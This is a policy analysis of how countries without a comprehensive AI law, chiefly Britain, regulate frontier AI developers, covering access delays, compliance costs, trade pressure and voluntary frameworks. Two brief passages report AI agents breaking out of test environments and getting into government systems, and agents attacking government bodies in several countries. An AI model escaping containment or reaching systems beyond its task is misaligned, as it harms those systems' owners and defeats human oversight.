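# Regulating Frontier AI Developers Without a Comprehensive AI Law

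## Frontier developers and the countries that host few of them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of task and that other companies can build it into many products. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights distinguished general-purpose models from task-specific systems. A spam filter is task-specific. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question, and its developers cannot list in advance everything customers will try with it. Many of these models now also drive agents, meaning software that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person approving each one.

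Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. Most are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI) and nearly all the rest are Chinese. An organisation that uses someone else's model in its own service is a deployer, or an "operator" in British cyber-security documents. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also runs ChatGPT on them. Legal definitions are hard to draft because the frontier moves, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category within a year.

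### From training to deployment

The developer first trains the model by running a very large body of text, images and code through it. Over weeks or months, this adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Further rounds of training shape its behaviour. The result is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run, so rule-makers care about theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found security measures in eight of them.

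Developers' staff test a model and put it to work before any customer sees it. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the British prime minister read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing and research body, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models," the institute wrote. It cited evidence that this speeds up development but called the eventual extent highly uncertain. A model can also do damage at this stage. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

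Developers release models to outsiders in different ways. Usually the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. In a trusted-access release, only selected organisations can use the model. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in this way in April 2026, after the model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, which lets anyone run the model and makes it impossible to recall.

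Deployment follows, when a bank or a hospital builds the model into a service. In practice these stages overlap, since a developer will often have a successor in internal use while the older model is still on sale. A rule that starts to apply at release will therefore often not cover the developer's best model.

### Why developers and deployers need different rules

According to the House of Commons Library briefing by Rough (2026), *AI safety*, the UK government takes AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI. Who can prevent a harm depends on what kind it is. Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for its emergency department on a model that it rents. The hospital decides which patient records the assistant can see and whether a nurse checks its advice. It cannot find out whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, and could do nothing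 about it if it knew. The developer knows nothing about the emergency department, but it can test the model for that risk, retrain it and restrict access.

Large developers can use their bargaining power to shift responsibility to companies less able to prevent harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that they have far too much freedom to pass liability by contract to deployers, who often have fewer resources and a poorer view of the risks. The committee wanted the duty to prevent harm to sit with whoever is best able to prevent it. California's frontier law and New York's RAISE Act go further and put duties on developers alone, as CSIS reported, whereas an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have bound the companies that supply computing power. Duties on developers alone don't cover mistakes made by deployers. If a firm connects an agent to its payroll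 system with no limit on payments, no test by the developer would have caught the mistake. But deployers are mostly local businesses that already answer to a financial, medical or workplace regulator, while frontier developers as a class have no such regulator in most countries.

### What each country has in force

A comprehensive AI statute is a single law that sets binding duties for AI across the whole economy, such as the EU AI Act. A framework law is a statute that sets goals and government tasks for AI but few or no penalties for companies. Most countries have neither. In the table below, the British and Canadian rows give the position in early December 2026, and the other rows give each country's main instrument as it stood early that year.

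| Country | Instrument in force | Binding duties on developers | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No AI statute; voluntary testing arrangements | None specific to frontier models | No frontier AI regulator; AISI tests models but cannot give orders |
| Canada | No AI statute; voluntary code on generative AI (2023) | None specific to frontier models; a bill covering chatbot services is before Parliament | No AI regulator; the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission |
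| Australia | National AI Plan and Guidance for AI Adoption (2025), both without legal force | None specific to frontier models | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025), a framework law | A duty to cooperate with government measures, without penalties | AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025), voluntary | None specific to frontier models | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
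| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024), voluntary | None specific to frontier models | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk management for the largest models; transparency duties; a local representative for large foreign firms | Ministry of Science and ICT |

South Korea, by contrast, imposes binding duties designed to cover foreign companies. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

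Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill would require chatbot services to reduce the risk that their chatbots pass on harmful content or behave harmfully, and to be open about when they report a user in crisis, according to dig.watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. These duties apply to services that the public already uses. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulations, so it is hard to judge yet how much the duties would demand.

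Britain has been more active but has no more law in place. In October the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen a cyber-security bill, then in the House of Lords, against AI risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). At the November hearing the prime minister proposed principles of human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good" as the start of an international conversation. Two parliamentary committees want legislation but disagree about its form. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought no single approach was sufficient and recommended combining several, including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

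### Duties that already apply elsewhere

Whatever a smaller country adopts comes on top of what the same companies already do for Brussels, Washington and Beijing.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. CSIS judges that no American state law covers as broad a range of models, risks or kinds of harm.

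US federal policy relies mainly on agreements with developers. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of publicly available services that can sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

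The rules in the CSIS comparison overlap a good deal. Most include a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A country that asks for the same document adds little work for developers, while requiring a different one would add more work and perhaps no more safety.

### What general law reaches and what it misses

Frontier developers are not outside the law in any of these countries. British law is a fair illustration.

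Data protection law covers personal data in a training set or a user's conversation, and it binds foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain. If the developer handled everyone's data properly, however, it does little about a model that can help an attacker shut down a water company. Consumer law forbids misleading claims and unfair terms, so it protects the buyer of a chatbot subscription much more than a bystander. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product must pay for injuries even without fault, but lawyers have long disputed whether software alone counts as a product, and there is no claim until someone suffers damage. Competition law deals with market power, so a competition authority would have no reason to act against a developer with a dangerous model but a tiny market share.

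The Computer Misuse Act 1990 looks more promising because it makes breaking into a computer a crime, but the offence depends on what a person knew and intended. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) lists reports of agents from American developers attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. If an agent does this during a task that nobody meant as an attack, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers what people encounter on social media and search services, so it does not apply to a model that only the developer's own engineers use.

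Narayan has argued that existing law does far more than this. He told an audience at his party's conference in autumn 2026 that copyright already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought the minister was overstating this. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner rather than a prohibition. The closest British test case also suggests that the law is weaker than Narayan claims. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of an image generator, then dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. If Narayan is right about the law, developers will train elsewhere and British users will still get the model.

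The remaining gaps are training, internal use and dangers that have not yet caused harm. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British arrangements, including weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment, and the lack of any requirement for safety evidence before release. When it introduced Bill C-34, the Government of Canada (2026) similarly acknowledged that, for online services in general, laws exist to respond after harm has happened, but very little requires a company to prevent it.

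Liability probably also helps prevent ordinary defects, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. That incentive is much weaker where the damage could exceed everything the company owns, where victims cannot trace the harm to one model, or where the developer's contracts have shifted the cost to its customers. Those conditions fit the severe harms that frontier rules mostly address.

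### Foreign companies, local dependence and private evidence

Countries that host few frontier AI developers depend on models from leading developers that are mostly foreign, and the developers hold most of the evidence about risk. These facts shape every later regulatory choice.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, but its parent company is American. The committee also slightly overstates the limit on jurisdiction, since Parliament can write duties for foreign companies that serve British users, as it has done in data protection. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that a clause tabled in October would impose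 such duties on AI companies anywhere in the world. Getting a company with few staff or assets in the UK to comply is harder than writing the duties.

The dependence involves both growth and security. Using OECD estimates, the committee estimated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. Narayan reported that British officials in two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments, and the government is now extending the work. Other governments can interrupt the supply. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Chinese open-weight models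 are cheap and cannot be withdrawn once a firm has a copy, but a regulator that finds a fault in one cannot have it recalled.

The developer has the training records, the test results and the logs of what its agents did, and outsiders mostly see what it chooses to show them. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister at the November hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Narayan said in October that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products, and confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But AISI has no legal right of access to the models. To keep that access, Narayan said, ministers spent several weeks lobbying the developers and the US government, at a royal gathering in Scotland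 and at the United Nations in New York.

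## What safety duties cost in access, investment and growth

Ministers who have to lobby for access to foreign models have an obvious reason not to annoy the companies that make them. On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that developers should have no legal duty to let outsiders test their models before release, because Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it imposed one. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports the interview and the opposing view of Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

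### Reynolds's case and Byrne's reply

Reynolds said the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China. He concluded that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also thought that getting rid of the risks was not as easy as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He preferred preparedness, work with other governments and a "sovereign capability" involving British firms. The government also plans to push for international rules when the UK hosts the G20 in 2027.

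South Korea already has binding duties for foreign developers, so the claim about "any one country" is wrong if taken literally. The stronger version is that a law in one mid-sized market can't change how an American company trains its models, and may only change whether that country's citizens can use them.

Byrne's answer doesn't quite address Reynolds's point. He is right that Parliament could set conditions for models, as it does for imported cars and medicines, but Reynolds was talking about how the companies would respond. Their disagreement depends on whether a developer would give up British customers, or make them wait, to avoid a test.

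A developer in that position would compare its profit in the country with the cost of the duty, and would also consider the precedent. If it makes £200 million a year in profit from British customers and the test costs £5 million, it stays. But if it expects sixty other countries to copy the law, each with a slightly different test, the total cost rises to about £300 million, and leaving Britain to deter them could save it money.

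Companies do sometimes withdraw services in response to regulation. When Canada's Online News Act required large platforms to pay publishers, Meta blocked news for its Canadian users in August 2023. Google threatened to do the same, but stayed after agreeing to pay C$100 million a year. A complete withdrawal is less likely for frontier AI, because news was worth little to Meta, whereas a frontier model is what its developer sells. The more realistic danger is that a developer holds back one new model for a few months while still selling the old one, which would cost it much less.

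Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Companies would have less reason to hand over unreleased models if the findings could be used in an enforcement case. Losing this access would matter because AISI tests what such tools can do. It found, for instance, that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours.

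However, a developer could put a new model on sale in London on the day of its American launch and still refuse AISI early access for testing. The officials' fear also applies most strongly when the tester enforces the rules or reports to whoever does, so separating testing from enforcement would address part of it. Few people in the British government seem to oppose testing itself. In the same week as the interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm.

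### How often models have arrived late

The best evidence on lost access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked which models reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages, so they are approximate.

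| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the model ranked most capable at the time | 71 days, web app only | none |

GovAI counted 68 cases of delay or non-release. The EU and UK figures add up to almost exactly that number, so a model delayed or withheld in both markets probably counts twice. If so, the 68 cases are about 9% of a possible 750, 375 in each market. GovAI tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 cases, or 7.5% of the 750. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, which leaves three in neither group.

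For Britain alone, the share mainly caused by regulation is between 4% and 7%. It is 7% if all 26 or so British cases were regulatory, and 4% if all twelve of the remaining cases were British. Smith, who objected to the government's October amendment on foreign AI firms, cited the 7% as proof that "regulatory friction" already delays British access. She is right that some friction exists, but the 7% includes non-regulatory delays, and most of the friction came from a kind of law that nobody is proposing as a frontier safety rule.

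That law was data protection. Developers ran into trouble mostly over training on personal data, and more often with models that handle images, audio or live video than with text models. Meta, which can train on what people post to its own services, had the highest rate of delay of the four companies. Without Meta, the rates for the other three must be below 11% and 7%.

Britain and the EU have broadly the same data protection law, yet the EU had about 50% more delays. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to language models. Arnal's *AI at Risk in the EU* makes the same case from Meta's experience. British authorities quickly settled that the company could train its generative model on first-party data, while contradictory readings in different member states caused delays in the EU. If this explanation is right,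 much of the delay in access comes from uncertainty about what a rule requires. A country could then impose a fairly demanding duty and lose little access if its regulator answered questions quickly. A vague duty with a slow regulator would do more damage, even if it were less demanding.

The delays have also become rarer. GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Companies have built up their legal departments and have more to gain from selling everywhere, and data protection authorities have answered many of the open questions.

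### What the release data leaves open

No strong evidence connects the EU AI Act to any of the delays. This offers limited reassurance because the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and so covered only the last ten months of an eight-year dataset. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ends. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026).

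Some developers had not published the summary of their training data that the Act requires. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries and was still missing 20 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Developers are supposed to list the websites they collected data from in the official template, but none had named specific sites. A duty that companies can ignore for a year will not delay many releases, so we can learn little from the record up to May 2026 about the burden of an enforced duty.

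Companies' public explanations for delays are also weak evidence, because a company with an unfinished product has an interest in blaming a regulator. In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the explanations circulating for late European launches: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and data protection law for Meta. But the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI didn't apply to anyone until nine months later, so they can't have obliged OpenAI to wait, though it may have been preparing for them early.

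Neither the EU nor the UK required a government test before release during the period, so GovAI's numbers can't directly refute Reynolds. This is their most serious limitation for the British debate. They do suggest that the strong form of his fear is less likely to come true. These companies still released about nine models in ten on time under data protection law, which carries fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Britain never had to wait for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines many benchmarks.

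John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should treat delay as one factor when they design and apply AI rules. A government that adopts a testing duty can check for delay fairly easily by recording how many days after the American launch each leading model arrives, and whether countries of similar size without such a duty got it sooner. If Britain adopts the duty and Australia and Canada wait just as long, the duty is probably not the cause.

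### The June 2026 withdrawal

The most abrupt loss of access so far followed an American export-control directive in June and was unrelated to any law in the countries affected. Anthropic withdrew Fable, which was on general sale, and Mythos, and customers had neither for 19 days.

In June, companies abroad lost models they had already built into their work, which was a worse kind of disruption than the delays in GovAI's data. During the EU's 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, European software companies could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as American ones. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

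So a government that avoids legislating to protect its access could still lose it. Reynolds could fairly reply that two risks are worse than one, and that Britain controls only the one it would create itself. But the precautions against an American order are much the same as those against a developer that threatens to leave. Public services can keep a second supplier under contract, test in advance whether they can switch, and hold a copy of an open-weight model for emergencies. If a hospital can change models in a day, an American order would do it less harm, and the government could more easily resist a developer's threats.

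Britain's access to trusted-access releases is harder to protect. GovAI names three from 2026: GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. A developer that leaves Britain out of a public release loses British sales, but a trusted-access release goes only to a small number of users the developer picks, so leaving out a British bank or agency costs it almost nothing. These may also be the models that a government most wants for defence. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP that somebody found in October with OpenAI's tools. Experts estimate that 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. A country without such tools would have to wait for others to find the flaws in its systems, and some of them would be attackers.

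### What compliance costs a frontier developer

Reliable public estimates of the monetary cost of frontier duties are lacking. The best-known official figures on AI compliance come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complies, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission had in mind task-specific products, such as software that sorts job applications, so the percentages don't carry over to a model that costs hundreds of millions to train.

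CSIS found that the rules it compared repeatedly require frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Testing and safeguards cost the most, but a developer does that work once for the whole world. If another country accepts the same work, the developer's added costs there are lawyers, engineers to answer questions, and perhaps a local office.

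A generous guess for compliance staff would be 50 people at $500,000 each, or $25 million a year. Meta alone made capital investments of roughly $70 billion in 2025, nearly three thousand times as much. If ten countries each required incompatible paperwork, the cost would rise to $250 million, still under half a percent of Meta's investments. These numbers are only illustrative, but staff costs would have to be many times higher to drive one of these companies out of a market.

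Delay is a bigger burden. If a government test takes six weeks and starts when the developer is ready to launch, the country gets the model six weeks late, or the developer holds up the launch everywhere. If the same test runs alongside the developer's own final checks, it may add no delay. A law can limit the delay by setting a deadline after which the developer may release the model even if the tester hasn't finished. That protects access, but it lets some models through before testing is complete when the testing body has too few staff.

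A rule that lets the government forbid a release costs even more, because the developer can't predict when, or whether, it will be able to sell. Such a rule makes companies' threats to leave believable, and Reynolds's argument is much stronger against it than against a duty to publish a document.

### Local firms and investment

Most businesses in a country like Britain or Australia rent models or adapt open-weight ones, so duties that apply only to developers of frontier models create no paperwork for them. These businesses can still face higher prices or get new models later than their American competitors. If a developer delays a release by six weeks, it loses six weeks of extra sales in one country, while a local software company may lose a contract to a rival that already has the better model.

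Rules without a size limit, by contrast, burden small companies more than large ones, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. The $25 million team in the example above would be a negligible expense for Meta but would bankrupt almost any start-up.

Research on data protection gives some idea of how broad rules affect investment and the supply of new products. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the US before and after the regulation took effect in 2018. Afterwards, EU companies had fewer financing rounds and raised less money than the US trend would have predicted. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and that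 half as many new ones were added.

These effects are large, and anyone planning AI duties for the whole economy should take them seriously. They are much weaker evidence about a law that covers perhaps ten companies, none of them a start-up in the country concerned. The data protection rules applied to every app with users in Europe, including those made by two-person teams. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have been ones the regulation was meant to discourage.

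Investors in British technology have other complaints. At an April evidence session for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the chair described the UK as Europe's biggest market, at $230 billion, and raised the shortage of capital for companies that have outgrown their first investors. A frontier safety law would not cause or fix that shortage.

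Some advocates claim that regulation attracts investment. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer argued that "right-sized" rules are good for innovators and investors alike, and pointed to British telecoms, where regulation helped the industry to grow. But telecoms regulation worked largely by making a former monopoly open its network to competitors, which directly created business for new companies. A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities directly creates business only for firms that sell testing. The peer's stronger point is that companies want clear and consistent rules, which GovAI's comparison of the EU with the UK supports.

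Doing without a law has costs for local firms too. In *AI report card update!* (January 2026), the British law firm Lewis Silkin expected companies to keep shifting towards contracts as their main protection against AI risk. Large firms can negotiate these contracts, but a small deployer mostly has to sign what the developer offers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that this often leaves the deployer with the liability. The deployer then pays for legal advice, insurance if it can get any, and its own tests of a model it can't see into. Nobody seems to have added these costs up, so comparisons between regulation and no regulation tend to count only the costs of regulation.

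### Trade pressure from Washington

The American government might object to a duty even if no developer did. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. That August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against any country whose "digital taxes, legislation, rules or regulations" he thought discriminatory. The export restrictions would hurt a country's AI industry much more than the loss of one developer.

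The threats have had mixed results. Canada dropped its digital services tax at the end of June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. South Korea promised in a trade agreement that November not to discriminate against American companies in its online platform rules, but its AI Basic Act still came into force two months later, with the low fines and grace period already described. Britain kept its digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. Washington suspended a separate technology agreement that December, reportedly in part because of the tax.

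It is harder to tell how much the pressure has shaped AI safety law in particular. Lewis Silkin expected the "Washington effect" to last through 2026 and pointed to the UK, where a year of promises had produced little binding AI legislation. The timing is consistent with that effect, but British ministers also had their own reasons to wait, including hopes of AI investment and a long dispute over copyright, so the delay alone doesn't show how much the pressure mattered.

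A frontier safety duty is probably easier to defend in a trade dispute than a digital tax, which moves money from American companies to a foreign treasury. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks, and another country could impose the same duty on American, Chinese and British developers alike. Copying American wording therefore helps with trade as well as compliance costs. The protection is incomplete, though, because the Trump administration has also attacked state AI laws, and a duty that in practice covered only American companies would still invite accusations of discrimination. Large fines based on worldwide turnover would make those accusations more likely.

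### Whether trust pays for the rules

Supporters of legislation also make an economic argument. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reasoned that Britain will gain from AI only if it spreads through the economy, that it won't spread if people don't trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. The government agrees that the gains depend on trust. Narayan, the AI minister, told a committee that the country would capture the opportunity "only if people adopt it with trust", according to a UK Parliament transcript. He and the Business Committee disagree about whether trust requires a statute.

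The committee's figure of £38 billion a year is based on an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth over ten years. The committee used the top of that range, both for this figure and for its estimate that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after a decade. The same method gives about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after a decade at the bottom of the range.

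The range comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies three quantities. The first is how much AI improves a worker's performance on a suitable task, which the paper sets at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results. The second is the share of tasks for which AI is useful. The third is the share of firms that use AI in their core business, which the paper projects from the spread of earlier technologies: electricity for the slow scenario, computers and the internet for the medium one, and mobile phones for the fast one. For Britain, the projected share of firms is between 30% and about 60% by 2034.

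The model can estimate the value of faster adoption, but it does not include trust, regulation or anything else that might speed adoption up. The OECD economists also had no comparable survey of current AI use in Britain, so they estimated it from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries.

Adoption also explains only part of the range. The gain is proportional to the share of firms that use AI, so doubling that share would raise it from 0.4 to roughly 0.8 points. Most of the remaining increase to 1.3 comes from a second assumption in the faster scenarios, that AI tools can help with more tasks. In the most exposed industries, the share of suitable tasks rises from about 50% to about 80%. So even if a safety law alone moved Britain from slow adoption to fast, which nobody has shown, it could account for perhaps half of the difference, or roughly £12 billion a year.

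The OECD figure is thus a fair measure of the potential gain from AI, but it isn't evidence that regulation helps to achieve it. Better evidence would come from asking firms why they decided against using AI. If they mostly cite fear of unsafe models, that would support the committee's argument, but a frontier law won't change the minds of firms that cite a lack of skills or poor data. The OECD economists' advice to governments is about infrastructure, skills, competition and making it easier for workers and capital to move between industries.

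The committee's other growth argument doesn't depend on public trust. It thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, which means testing and checking AI systems for others. A legal duty would create customers for that industry, since developers would spend part of their compliance budgets on outside checks. The committee didn't estimate how much business this would bring, and the work could just as easily go to American testers who already know the developers.

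Reynolds can draw on the same OECD work, in which Filippucci and colleagues state that the gains depend on both adoption and access to the world's most advanced models. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect adoption over ten years, but a lasting loss of access would reduce both the number of firms that find AI worth using and the number of tasks it can do for them.

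## Relying on guidance, voluntary commitments and framework laws

A government that fears losing access to frontier models can ask developers to adopt safety measures instead of requiring them to. It publishes guidance, collects public commitments and leaves regulators to apply existing laws. A company that misbehaves is expected to suffer damage to its reputation or lose public contracts. A framework law such as Japan's puts some of this approach into statute.

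Voluntary commitments work only if they are specific enough for someone outside the company to identify a breach. Customers, investors or ministers must then respond in a way that costs the company more than keeping the commitment would have. A smaller country will struggle to impose that cost. Suppose its government spends $20 million a year on models from a developer that earns $20 billion. Cancelling every contract would cost the developer 0.1% of its revenue, and government staff would lose their tools.

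### Singapore: guidance and testing tools

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in May 2024. Of its nine subjects, disclosure is the most relevant to frontier developers. It proposes something like a food label for models, covering their training data, test results, safety measures, known risks and intended uses. The framework also leaves room for policymakers to set a risk threshold above which models would get extra oversight, but doesn't set one.

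A second framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents and is aimed mostly at the organisations that use them, which should limit what an agent can access and make a named person accountable for it. Singapore also offers free testing software, and in 2025 it ran a pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. These measures can give a Singaporean bank a lot of practical help, but the bank still has to rely on the developer's claims about what the underlying model can do.

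Neither framework lets anyone demand a document from a developer, and a developer that declines to fill in the "food label" faces no penalty. By contrast, the Personal Data Protection Commission can demand records when it investigates a breach of data protection law, and it can fine a large company up to 10% of its turnover in Singapore. Singapore does legislate quickly once it sees a particular harm (in October 2024 it banned deepfakes of election candidates), so its guidance carries an implied threat of legislation. That threat is more credible for content that Singaporeans see than for a training run in another country.

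### India: no new law for now

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. According to Hill (2025), they are meant to encourage responsible adoption. The guidelines conclude that current risks don't call for a separate AI law, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". They ask companies to adopt voluntary safeguards, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. A new AI Governance Group coordinates the ministries, advised by an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute, but the guidelines give none of these bodies power over developers.

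The strongest power to demand information comes from older cyber-security law. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, requires companies to report cyber incidents within six hours. It can also order them to hand over information, and refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison. That power is limited to cyber-security, so an official can't use it to find out whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen.

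India has also shown how fast guidance can change. On 1 March 2024 the ministry advised platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and a minister explained that the requirement applied only to large platforms. On 15 March a new advisory dropped it. Amending a statute would have taken much longer. But the first advisory had warned of legal consequences, so for two weeks companies could not be sure whether ignoring it would break the law.

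### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. Article 7 obliges businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, work out a response, and give companies guidance or advice. Together they allow officials to open an inquiry and question a developer, which has a legal duty to cooperate. The Act sets no deadline for answering and no fine for refusing. When parliament passed the Act, Japanese newspapers described publicity as the likely sanction.

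The Japanese government has made requests of this kind to foreign companies at least twice. In October 2025, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after users of its video generator, Sora 2, produced clips full of Japanese cartoon characters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised rights holders more control, so the request may have changed little. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards after the Grok chatbot produced sexualised images of real people. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI, said the government would consider every option if nothing improved. X restricted the feature that month, but Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, was also investigating and could impose large fines. We cannot tell from either case what a developer would do if Japan were the only country asking.

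In June 2023 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data, and under the country's data protection law it could have followed the warning with an order. The AI Promotion Act doesn't provide for such orders. It probably works best on Japanese companies, which expect to deal with the same ministries for decades and have good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. An American developer with a sales office in Tokyo has less reason to do so.

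### Australia: eleven months of relying on existing law

In September 2024 the Australian government published a voluntary AI safety standard and, as Public Spectrum reported, proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and the most capable general-purpose models. In December 2025 its National AI Plan dropped the proposed guardrails and relied on existing law instead. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, left each regulator in charge of AI harms in its own field. It gave a new AI Safety Institute the job of testing models, advising the regulators and hearing from them about gaps in the law.

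The chapter separates "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build models and what the models can do, from "downstream" harms to people affected by the models' use. The regulators had legal powers but dealt mainly with downstream harms, while the institute studied upstream risks but could only advise. So nobody had the power to make a frontier developer answer questions about an upstream risk.

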